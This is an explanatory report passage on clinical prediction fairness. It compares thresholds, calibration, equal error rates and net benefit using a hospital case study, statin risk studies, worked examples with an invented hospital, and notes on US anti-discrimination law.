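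None of the four studies started from a threshold already tuned for F1 and then equalized both true and false positive rates, the case in which theory predicts the largest loss in F1.

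## A New York hospital system with explicit limits on the loss

Before a hospital adjusts a model, it must decide how much performance it is willing to give up. Researchers have proposed general figures, such as keeping 90% of the original F1, but a hospital must also consider how many patients its staff can follow up. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) describes how NYC Health + Hospitals defined success for two of its own models. NYC Health + Hospitals is New York City's public hospital network and a safety-net provider, which treats patients whether or not they can pay.

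One model predicts acute visits for asthma and the other predicts unplanned readmissions. Mackin and colleagues compared each model's false negative rate, the share of cases it missed, across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest gaps were between racial and ethnic groups for asthma and between types of insurance for readmission, so they adjusted each model for that attribute alone. They tried group-specific thresholds, chosen to make the gap in missed cases as small as possible, and reject option classification. A method succeeded if it met three conditions:

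1. The gap in missed cases was under 5 percentage points for every group.
2. Accuracy fell by less than 10%.
3. The alert rate, another name for the selection rate, changed by less than 20%.

Group-specific thresholds met all three criteria and reject option classification did not. HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a summary of a health-technology conference session that appears to describe the same project, reports that the models were commercial. The team found the documentation of open-source mitigation tools sparse and outdated, so it wrote its own code in R and published it with a playbook for other health systems with few resources.

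Dang and colleagues, by contrast, ranked reject option classification among the two best methods. They set no limit on alerts, which may explain part of the difference, because the method searches for a new shared threshold and can greatly change the number of patients flagged.

### The limits applied to the invented hospital

The invented hospital from the worked example has 10,000 patients, of whom 900 are ill. With one threshold for everybody, the model flags 918 patients, 520 of them ill. Its accuracy is 92.2%, and the share of ill patients it misses is 20 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

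The table applies the three conditions to the four options from that example and to two new rules. The first new rule is a reject option band, which flags borderline patients in group B and does not flag borderline patients in group A. Suppose it lowers group A's true and false positive rates to 0.54 and 0.038 and raises group B's to 0.50 and 0.04. The second new rule flags nobody. Changes in accuracy, alerts and F1 are percentages of the original value, which is the natural reading of the New York limits.

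| Rule | Gap in missed cases | Accuracy | Alerts | F1 | Ill patients found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: lower B's threshold | 0 | −1% | +15% | −3% | +20 | Passes |
| Option 2: equalized odds with random decisions | 0 | −3% | +38% | −13% | +20 | Fails on alerts |
| Option 3: raise A's threshold | 0 | +1% | −41% | −13% | −160 | Fails on alerts |
| Option 4: equalized odds, balanced-accuracy objective | 0 | −18% | +231% | −32% | +245 | Fails on accuracy and alerts |
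| Reject option band | 4 points | 0% | −9% | −3% | −38 | Passes |
| Flag nobody | 0 | −1% | −100% | −100% | −520 | Fails on alerts |

The accuracy limit rules out only option 4, which the alert limit would rule out anyway. It would allow option 2, which lowers F1 by 13%, and option 3, which misses 160 more patients.

The reject option band passes all three conditions even though the model finds 38 fewer ill patients than before (48 fewer in group A and 10 more in group B). F1 doesn't reflect this loss either, since the band scores slightly higher than option 1 (0.557 versus 0.553) although option 1 finds 58 more ill patients.

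Allowing a gap of up to 5 points reduces the loss in F1. Suppose the hospital lowers group B's threshold only until the model finds 56% of the ill patients in that group, with a false positive rate of, say, 6%. The gap is then 4 points, alerts rise by 10%, and F1 falls by 0.011, compared with 0.019 under option 1.

### Accuracy limits when the outcome is rare

When fewer than 10% of patients are ill, a model that flags nobody is more than 90% accurate. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, flagging nobody meets a 10% limit on the loss of accuracy, however good the original model was.

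The limit is almost as weak for models that do flag people. The number of wrong decisions is

errors = patients flagged + ill patients − 2 × ill patients flagged

The hypothetical hospital starts with 778 errors, and a 10% fall in accuracy would allow 1,700. If it still flags 918 patients, it reaches 1,700 errors only when the number of ill patients among those flagged drops from 520 to 59. If it flags 20% more patients, that number has to drop to about 150. If it flags 20% fewer, it stays below 1,700 errors even if every flag is wrong.

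The same limit is much stricter for a common outcome. Suppose that half of 10,000 patients are ill and the model finds 60% of them with a false positive rate of 5%, which gives an accuracy of 77.5%. If the number of alerts stays the same, accuracy falls by 10% when the model finds about 2,610 ill patients instead of 3,000, a loss of 13%. The corresponding loss in the invented hospital is 89%.

A hospital that wants to protect ill patients can limit the loss directly, for example by requiring the adjusted model to find at least as many of them as the original. That requirement would rule out the reject option band and option 3. It doesn't limit false alarms, so the hospital would still need the alert limit or a limit on net benefit. If four false alarms count as much as one ill patient found, net benefit falls by 2% under option 1, 6% under the reject option band, 15% under option 2 and 25%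 under option 3.

All of these limits compare the adjusted model with the original, so they do not measure whether the original performed well. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that two common point scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, missed between 63% and 75% of readmissions. A score that missed 70% of readmissions in every group would meet the New York condition on the gap, because there would be no difference between groups.

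That study also cautions that hospital data do not capture every readmission and that the omissions probably affect disadvantaged patients more. Its own records left out admissions in other states. Suppose that 100 patients with one type of insurance return to hospital within a month, and that the model had flagged 60 of them. If 20 of the 40 it missed went to a hospital in another state, the records show only 80 readmissions, and the measured miss rate is 25% instead of 40%. That 15-point error is three times as large as the gap that the New York limit allows.

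A hospital needs about 740 patients with the outcome in each group to measure a gap to within 5 points, compared with the 184 given earlier for 10 points. With 184, random variation would produce a gap of 5 points or more about a third of the time, even if the model served both groups equally well.

### What the alert limit accepts and rejects

In the invented hospital, the alert limit does most of the work. Because it applies in both directions, it rejects option 2 for raising too many alerts and option 3 for raising too few. The limit on increases also caps the loss of F1, as long as the model still finds as many ill patients as before. In that case the share of F1 that remains is at least

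(patients flagged + ill patients) / (1.2 × patients flagged + ill patients)

which is 91% in the invented hospital and can never be less than five sixths.

But whether an adjustment meets the alert limit depends partly on the size of the group that the hospital is trying to help, which has little to do with whether the adjustment is worthwhile. Option 1 raises alerts by only 15% because group B is a fifth of the patients. If group B were half of the patients, with 5,000 in each group and the same prevalences and error rates, option 1 would raise alerts from 720 to 1,055, or 47%, and fail. If the limit applied to each group separately, option 1 would fail in both cases, because alerts in group B nearly triple.

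Using the limit also assumes that the original threshold was correct. If the invented hospital had started at the default threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged 508 patients. Moving to option 1 would then more than double the alerts and break the limit, even though F1 would rise and the model would find 195 more ill patients.

Tran and colleagues' matched cutoffs for undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease are a real example of this. Judging from the ordinary model's sensitivity and precision, the cutoffs raised the number of flags by about 50% to 125%, depending on the group, with hardly any change in F1. A hospital with the New York limits would have had to reject these cutoffs.

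A 20% limit is easier to defend if the original alert rate reflects what staff can handle. But then the hospital can state its capacity as a number of alerts.

### A fixed number of alerts

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, build the capacity limit into the choice of threshold. They use one threshold for all groups and score each candidate with a weighted sum,

loss = α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × largest gap in true positive rates

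where the hospital chooses the weights α, β and γ. They find the threshold with the lowest loss, and then the threshold at which the number of flagged people just fits the capacity. The higher of the two applies. If the preferred threshold would flag 3,000 patients and the staff can see 1,000, the hospital uses the threshold that flags 1,000.

In tests on three datasets, the capacity limit set the final threshold in more than 80% of the combinations of weights and capacities the researchers tried. They conclude that a hospital can use a fairness objective in practice only if capacity takes priority over it. With capacity for 25% of people, their method found 41% to 70% of the positive cases.

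Prevalence accounts for some of that range, because a model can't find a larger share of cases than capacity divided by prevalence. In the opioid data, where 54% of treatment episodes ended early, a clinic that could act on 25% of patients would find at most 46% of those who leave early. When 9% of patients are ill, the same capacity could in principle cover all of them, and it mainly determines how many false alarms the staff can tolerate.

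The conclusion that capacity outweighs fairness also depends partly on using a single threshold for all groups. Once capacity fixes that threshold, the hospital can't adjust it to reduce the gap between groups. With a separate threshold for each group, the hospital can keep the total number of alerts fixed and divide them differently.

Suppose the invented hospital can follow up 918 patients, as many as it flags now, and wants equal true positive rates. It can raise group A's threshold and lower group B's until the model finds 56% of ill patients in both, with false positive rates of, say, 4.1% in group A and 6% in group B:

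| | One threshold | Equal opportunity within capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in group A (ill patients among them) | 840 (480) | 743 (448) |
| Alerts in group B (ill patients among them) | 78 (40) | 170 (56) |
| All alerts (ill patients among them) | 918 (520) | 913 (504) |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

About a third of the 97 patients who lose their flags in group A are ill, compared with about a sixth of the 92 who gain flags in group B. The hospital finds 16 fewer ill patients in total, and F1 falls by 0.016, slightly less than under option 1. Under option 1, the hospital finds 36 more ill patients than under this rule but issues 139 more alerts.

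Staying within capacity means that 32 more ill patients in group A go unflagged and lose follow-up. A hospital that can accept 20% more alerts could avoid this, since that limit allows about 1,100 alerts, enough for option 1. A hospital already at capacity would have to decide whether finding 16 more ill patients in the smaller group justifies missing 32 more in the larger one.

### Thresholds by race under US law

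The New York team adjusted one model by insurance and the other by race and ethnicity. Adjusting by race and ethnicity carries more legal risk in the United States. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, but it does not list insurance. A rule of May 2024 extends the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI (Federal Register, 2024). According to HHS, the federal health department, hospitals must also take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination when such tools use race or another protected characteristic. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extend sex discrimination to gender identity, but the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains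 in force (Federal Register, 2026).

It is doubtful whether the law allows a hospital to meet this duty by giving each race its own threshold. In July 2026 HHS ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and criticized race-based decisions made to reduce the risk of enforcement. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change also removed a provision allowing special consideration of race to reach underserved groups. Persad, in *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts*, argues that policies classifying patients by race will have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and will have difficulty doing so. Singh and colleagues call group-specific thresholds unlawful, but the statutes they cite cover hiring and credit. None of these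 sources settles whether a clinical threshold that corrects a measured gap in missed cases is lawful. A hospital can avoid classifying patients by race by lowering a single threshold for everyone. In the invented hospital, however, finding 60% of group B's ill patients that way would take far more alerts than option 1, because most of the newly flagged patients would be in group A.

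## Statin treatment and the dispute over equal error rates

The New York team capped the gap in missed cases and limited what the hospital could lose in meeting that cap. Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, challenges the cap. Doctors prescribe statins to prevent heart attacks and strokes, and the benefit outweighs the side effects only above a certain level of risk. If the risk estimates are right, and preventing a heart attack is worth the same in every patient, that threshold is the same for every group. Equalizing error rates then means treating some people below the threshold and leaving others above it untreated.

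### One guideline and three risk models

In 2019 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advised doctors to consider a statin for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease was above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin for those whose risk was above 20%. Doctors calculated the risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which have separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The equations overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others.

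Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in the preprint *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, tested two ways of correcting such estimates, using data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six US cohort studies. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 80% of the people, then used another 10% to recalibrate its scores separately for each combination of race and sex, which is a form of post-processing. They trained a third model with a penalty for differences between the groups in false positive and false negative rates at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They preferred this penalty to equalized odds post-processing because earlier work had found that the penalty damaged calibration less.

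They checked calibration at the two risk thresholds doctors use to make decisions. Their measure is the threshold minus the observed risk among people whose score equals that threshold. The table lists the observed risks calculated from this difference.

| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
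| Observed risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Spread between groups in miscalibration at 20% (standard deviation) | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

With the equalized odds model, a doctor who followed the guideline would offer statins to people whose real risk was about 4% and withhold high-intensity treatment until it was about 44%. AUROC fell only from 0.827 to 0.822. The penalty did narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates fell from 0.094 to 0.054.

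Recalibration, by contrast, brought the scores into line with the guideline at the 7.5% threshold but widened the spread in false negative rates there from 0.020 to 0.038. At the 20% threshold, it improved calibration on average but worsened it for some groups. Among Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to an observed risk of about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after, though with a wide margin of error. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect this happened because too few people in the recalibration sample had high predicted risks.

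Foryciarz and colleagues conclude that developers should put calibration at the relevant thresholds first, and that comparing error rates can mislead when a guideline fixes the threshold. Their argument depends on the threshold being well chosen, and the choice of 7.5% was partly a matter of judgement. The committee that chose it compared the number of people treated for each cardiovascular event prevented with the number treated for each extra case of diabetes caused. Foryciarz and colleagues calculate that counting the two outcomes as equally bad would have put the threshold at about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones.

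### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict is arithmetic, and a better algorithm cannot remove it. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) for the general result. It takes two lines to derive. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average there equals the group's prevalence, p. Write x for the average score of the ill patients and y for the average score of the healthy ones. Then

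p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives ill patients an average score of 0.40 in each of two groups. Healthy patients must then average 0.067 in a group with 10% prevalence and 0.032 in a group with 5% prevalence. The healthy averages can match only if the prevalences match or if ill patients average 1, which means perfect prediction. This is why Pleiss and colleagues could equalize only one of the two error rates while keeping calibration.

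Chouldechova (2017) reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions. From the definitions of the rates,

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different prevalences, their precision has to differ. Under option 2 in the invented hospital, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.08. Of the patients flagged, 45% are ill in group A and 28% in group B. A doctor who assumes that a flag means the same risk of illness in both groups will misjudge the risk in at least one of them.

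A model can have equal error rates across groups without any adjustment and still be miscalibrated within them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when a disease looks the same in two groups but is more common in one. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is nine times as frequent among the ill as among the healthy. Someone with that pattern has a 50% risk if the prevalence in their group is 10%, and a 32% risk if it is 5%. A model that does not know the group gives both the same score, so at any threshold it has the same error rates in both groups. But the score is too high for the group with lower prevalence and too low for the other. Adding group membership to the model corrects the scores but makes the error rates unequal.

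### Net benefit in the invented hospital

Net benefit can also be written with counts, where n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

A rule that flags nobody scores zero. A hospital with a t of 10% accepts nine false alarms for each ill patient found, and a hospital with a t of 30% accepts 2.3. The table applies both values of t to the rules from the worked example.

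| Rule | F1 | Net benefit, t = 10% | Net benefit, t = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 0.57 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Option 1: equal opportunity, by lowering B's threshold | 0.55 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Option 2: equalized odds, with random decisions | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Option 3: equalized odds, by raising A's threshold | 0.50 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Option 4: equalized odds, balanced-accuracy objective | 0.39 | 0.051 | −0.021 |
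| Balanced-accuracy objective, no parity | 0.40 | 0.054 | −0.019 |

Option 4 has the worst F1 in the table, but at t = 10% it does better than the single threshold and every other parity rule. It finds 245 more ill patients than the single threshold and raises 1,877 more false alarms. That is 7.7 extra false alarms for each extra ill patient found, which is worthwhile for a hospital that would accept nine. At t = 30%, Option 4 is worse than flagging nobody.

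None of this makes parity itself beneficial. The rules in the last two rows produce the same number of false alarms, but the one without parity finds 24 more ill patients, which is worth 0.0024 at any t. Option 4 does well at t = 10% because its thresholds are low, which is what a hospital with that t would want.

The reason why parity cannot help in this calculation is that flagging a patient with a true risk of η adds

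(η − t) / (1 − t)

to the count of ill patients found, net of false alarms. The amount is positive above t and negative below it in any group, so with calibrated scores any threshold other than t loses something. Option 1 flags 134 extra people in group B whose average risk is 15%. At t = 20% each of them costs a little, and the total is equivalent to losing 8.5 ill patients.

As with F1, the argument depends on calibration within each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes that, compared with treating everybody or nobody, a model calibrated over a whole population does no harm on average but can still do harm in a subgroup.

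The same calculation makes F1 a weaker measure of the loss from enforcing parity. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) compared four hypothetical tests for a cancer with a prevalence of 20%. They assumed that doctors would do a biopsy once the risk of cancer reached 5% to 10%.

| Sensitivity, specificity | F1 | Net benefit, t = 10% |
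|---|---|---|
| 60%, 90% | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| 90%, 60% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| 95%, 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| 99%, 47% | 0.48 | 0.151 |

The test that misses 40% of the cancers has the highest F1, but at this threshold its net benefit is no greater than that of a biopsy for everyone. The F2 and F3 scores weight recall more heavily than precision, but this does not reliably fix the problem. F3 ranks the four tests correctly at a prevalence of 20% but ranks the wrong one first at 12.5%, so a researcher would have to know the prevalence in advance to choose the weight. Net benefit requires someone to specify the threshold t, but Assel and Vickers reply that a doctor who cannot say at what risk a biopsy is worthwhile cannot use a risk model anyway.

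### A test on 5.8 million insurance records

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these arguments hold for real models. They hypothesized that models built for parity, or for the worst-served group, would give no group more benefit than calibrated models with well-chosen thresholds. They used US insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The estimated ten-year incidence of cardiovascular events was 8.3% among Asian patients, 10.4% among Hispanic patients, 11.0% among white patients and 13.6% among Black patients.

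The baseline was a single model trained on everyone with no fairness goal. The researchers compared it with models trained separately for each group, models penalized for differences between groups in AUROC or average prediction error, and models trained to do as well as possible in the worst-served group. In a second experiment, they penalized violations of equalized odds at five strengths, from 0.01 to 10.

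They measured net benefit in cardiovascular events avoided, at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%. This figure combines trial evidence that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol cuts risk by 22% with an average reduction of 1.29 mmol/L in this population. Their formula reduces to ordinary net benefit multiplied by 0.275 × (1 − t), where t is the threshold, so it ranks models in the same order at a given threshold.

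Pfohl and colleagues also calculated calibrated net benefit, for which they moved the threshold to the score at which the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%. No alternative beat the baseline on this measure in any group. Some did slightly better on net benefit without this adjustment because their scores happened to be better calibrated, but recalibrating the baseline would have achieved as much.

As the equalized odds penalty grew stronger, the groups' error rates converged, but AUROC fell steadily in every group. With the two weakest penalties, calibration improved and net benefit hardly changed. With the strongest, the scores bunched around the average incidence and net benefit fell sharply in every group. Most of that loss came from miscalibration and disappeared after the thresholds were adjusted. But the adjustment made the gaps in error rates at least as large as the baseline's. A hospital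 therefore had to choose between the net benefit and equal error rates, and the baseline already provided the net benefit.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is strong, but the evidence for its size is weaker because most of the results appear only in plots. About 82% of the people left the data before ten years because they changed insurer, died or were prescribed a statin. Pfohl and colleagues compensated by giving more weight to similar people who stayed, which works only if people with the same records had the same risk whether they left or stayed. They tested penalties during training, not post-processing, but the theory applies to both because post-processing directly moves a group's threshold away from t.

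The same research team had earlier reported that fairness methods reduced performance for every patient group when predicting hospital death, long stays and readmission. On that basis, Stanford HAI told policymakers in *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) that every technical fix for unfairness lowers accuracy. That claim is too broad, because a fix can improve performance when a model starts from a badly chosen threshold.

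### Replies and tests since 2022

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues extended the argument from statins to prediction in general. They examined six ways in which groups can differ, such as in how common a disease is or how it presents, and found that in none of them is the best possible model guaranteed to perform equally well in both groups. In simulations, giving the model access to group membership generally improved net benefit, while sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions. They therefore suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble the group being assessed, for example in its distribution of risk scores, before comparing performance. If the gap disappears, differences in risk explain it, although a model that fits a group badly can also pass this check.

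Another response keeps the interest in fairness and changes what is compared. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that net benefit is unsuitable for comparing groups as it stands. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is common. They add the missing term:

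subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × (TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t))

where λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A group with no disease scores 1, and one in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0.

They applied it to a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants, a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58. The values are per 10,000 people.

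| Group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The model narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66) without a parity constraint, because it helped most where the disease was most common. Referring a random 5% of people, which gives both groups equal error rates, narrowed the gap by 25 but made both groups worse off. A model without ethnicity gave Asian participants 32 less than the model that included it, because it underestimated their risk.

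Comparing net benefit between groups can mislead when the outcome is more common in one group. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model of prolonged opioid use after surgery on 397,150 US veterans. They propose parity in standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by prevalence, over a range of thresholds. For patients who had taken opioids before, the model was useful only from a threshold of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in the general cohort. They treat this as a disparity that calls for monitoring. But prolonged use was much more common among those patients. When an outcome is common, it is hard for a model to improve on treating everyone at a low threshold, so part of the difference would remain even with a perfectly fair model.

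The case for a common threshold also assumes that finding an ill patient is worth the same in each group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, drop that assumption. In their example, treating an ill patient adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in the other. Unnecessary treatment lowers it by 4 and 3 points respectively, so both groups have the same best threshold, 6.25%. A model finds 90% of the ill in the first group and 98% in the second. Its pooled net benefit is 0.469, slightly above the 0.467 from treating everyone. Yet total quality of life is slightly higher if doctors treat everyone, because the patients the model misses are mostly those who would gain most. They suggest calculating net benefit in each group first and looking more closely when the results favor different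 strategies in different groups.

This is a reason for group-specific thresholds that is unrelated to parity. Suppose that t is 20% in the invented hospital, but finding an ill patient in group B is twice as valuable, perhaps because those patients have fewer other chances of a diagnosis. Then eight false alarms per ill patient found are acceptable in group B instead of four, and its threshold should be 11%. Option 1 becomes an improvement, because it raises only 5.7 extra false alarms for each extra ill patient found.

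The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) also changes the statin thresholds, basing treatment decisions on the new PREVENT equations instead of the Pooled Cohort Equations. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), the new risk categories are low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more), and doctors may consider treatment from 3%. The new estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, so a 3% cut-off now covers about as many US adults as a 5% cut-off did before. The 7.5% and 20% thresholds in both statin studies are therefore out of date, but the revision supports the studies' main point that a threshold is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated. Roughly halving both the scores and the threshold changes little overall, but if the old equations were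 less accurate for some groups than for others, the change will move patients in those groups across the threshold.

### When records undercount illness

Like the F1 losses in the worked example, these calculations depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* lists biology alongside societal, data and algorithmic bias as possible sources of unequal performance, and a hospital may not be able to tell from its records which one is responsible. If doctors miss more illness in one group, a score calibrated to the records will underestimate that group's risk and still pass calibration checks against those records.

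Suppose that group B in the invented hospital has 150 ill patients, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of them. A score calibrated to the records gives patients in this group two thirds of their true risk. At a threshold of 20%, a patient in group B needs a true risk of 30% to be flagged.

Equal opportunity does better here. If the model scores undiagnosed ill patients similarly to diagnosed ones, the diagnosed are a fair sample of all ill patients, so the true positive rate in the records is accurate and equalizing it equalizes detection for everyone who is ill. The single threshold flags 20 of the 50 undiagnosed patients, and option 1 flags 30. At t = 20%, the single threshold has the higher net benefit when calculated from the records, with 420.5 ill patients per 10,000 against 412 for option 1. With the missing diagnoses restored, option 1 has the higher net benefit, with 449.5 against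 445.5.

The advantage depends on why the diagnoses are missing. People who rarely see a doctor have sparse records as well as missing diagnoses, so a model may give them low scores. The true positive rate calculated from recorded diagnoses would then overstate how well the model works for their group, and equalizing that rate across groups would still miss many of them.

Pfohl and colleagues accept the objection and limit their conclusions to outcomes that are equally well recorded in all groups. They cite Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), whose study of an algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness showed that such errors can hide serious miscalibration against the outcome that matters. They advise working out how the error arises and then judging the model against an outcome less likely to have it. Heart attacks and strokes are harder to overlook than depression or early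 dementia, so the objection is weaker for statins than for many of the conditions in this report. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues add that when the data leave people out selectively, neither comparisons of performance between groups nor their own reweighted checks can be trusted without assumptions about who is missing.

### Equal detection as a claim of justice

The other defence of equal error rates applies even when the records are accurate. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* notes that fairness in clinical prediction most often means equal sensitivity, alone or with equal specificity. It treats the choice of metric as a policy decision whose trade-offs differ between critical care and screening.

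Under the single threshold in the invented hospital, an ill patient has a 60% chance of detection in group A and a 40% chance in group B. The chance is lower in group B largely because other members of the group are healthier, which is hard to justify to someone whose disease went unnoticed. Option 1 makes the chances equal, but it flags a group B patient with a 20% risk and not a group A patient with the same risk, who then also has grounds for complaint. Option 1 follows the principle of treating people equally if they are in fact ill, while the single threshold follows the principle of treating people equally if they look the same when the doctor decides. A doctor can follow only the second principle with an individual patient, because nobody yet knows who is ill. A health system planning a screening programme can consider the first, and could decide that closing the gap justifies option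 1's loss of net benefit, which is equivalent to 8.5 ill patients at t = 20%. The levelling-down objection applies to option 3 but not to option 1.

Calibration also guarantees little for the worse-served group. If 5% of patients in group B have the outcome, a model that gives every one of them a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated for that group, but at a threshold of 10% it flags none of them. Pfohl and colleagues concede that calibration does not account for the benefit a better model could have provided. The proper remedy is better data or a better model for that group, but a hospital using a vendor's model can only change thresholds, and a wide gap in detection rates between groups may be its first sign that the model is poor.

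When resources are limited, some trade-off between groups is unavoidable. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also modelled lung cancer screening for 480,488 people, with a threshold of 1.5%. Without a limit on scans, each group can have its best threshold at no loss to the others. When they capped scans at 3% of people, they could favour the most deprived fifth by giving it a lower threshold than everyone else. Across the efficient choices, net benefit in the most deprived group varied by 4.2 per 10,000 people, while overall net benefit varied by only 0.8.
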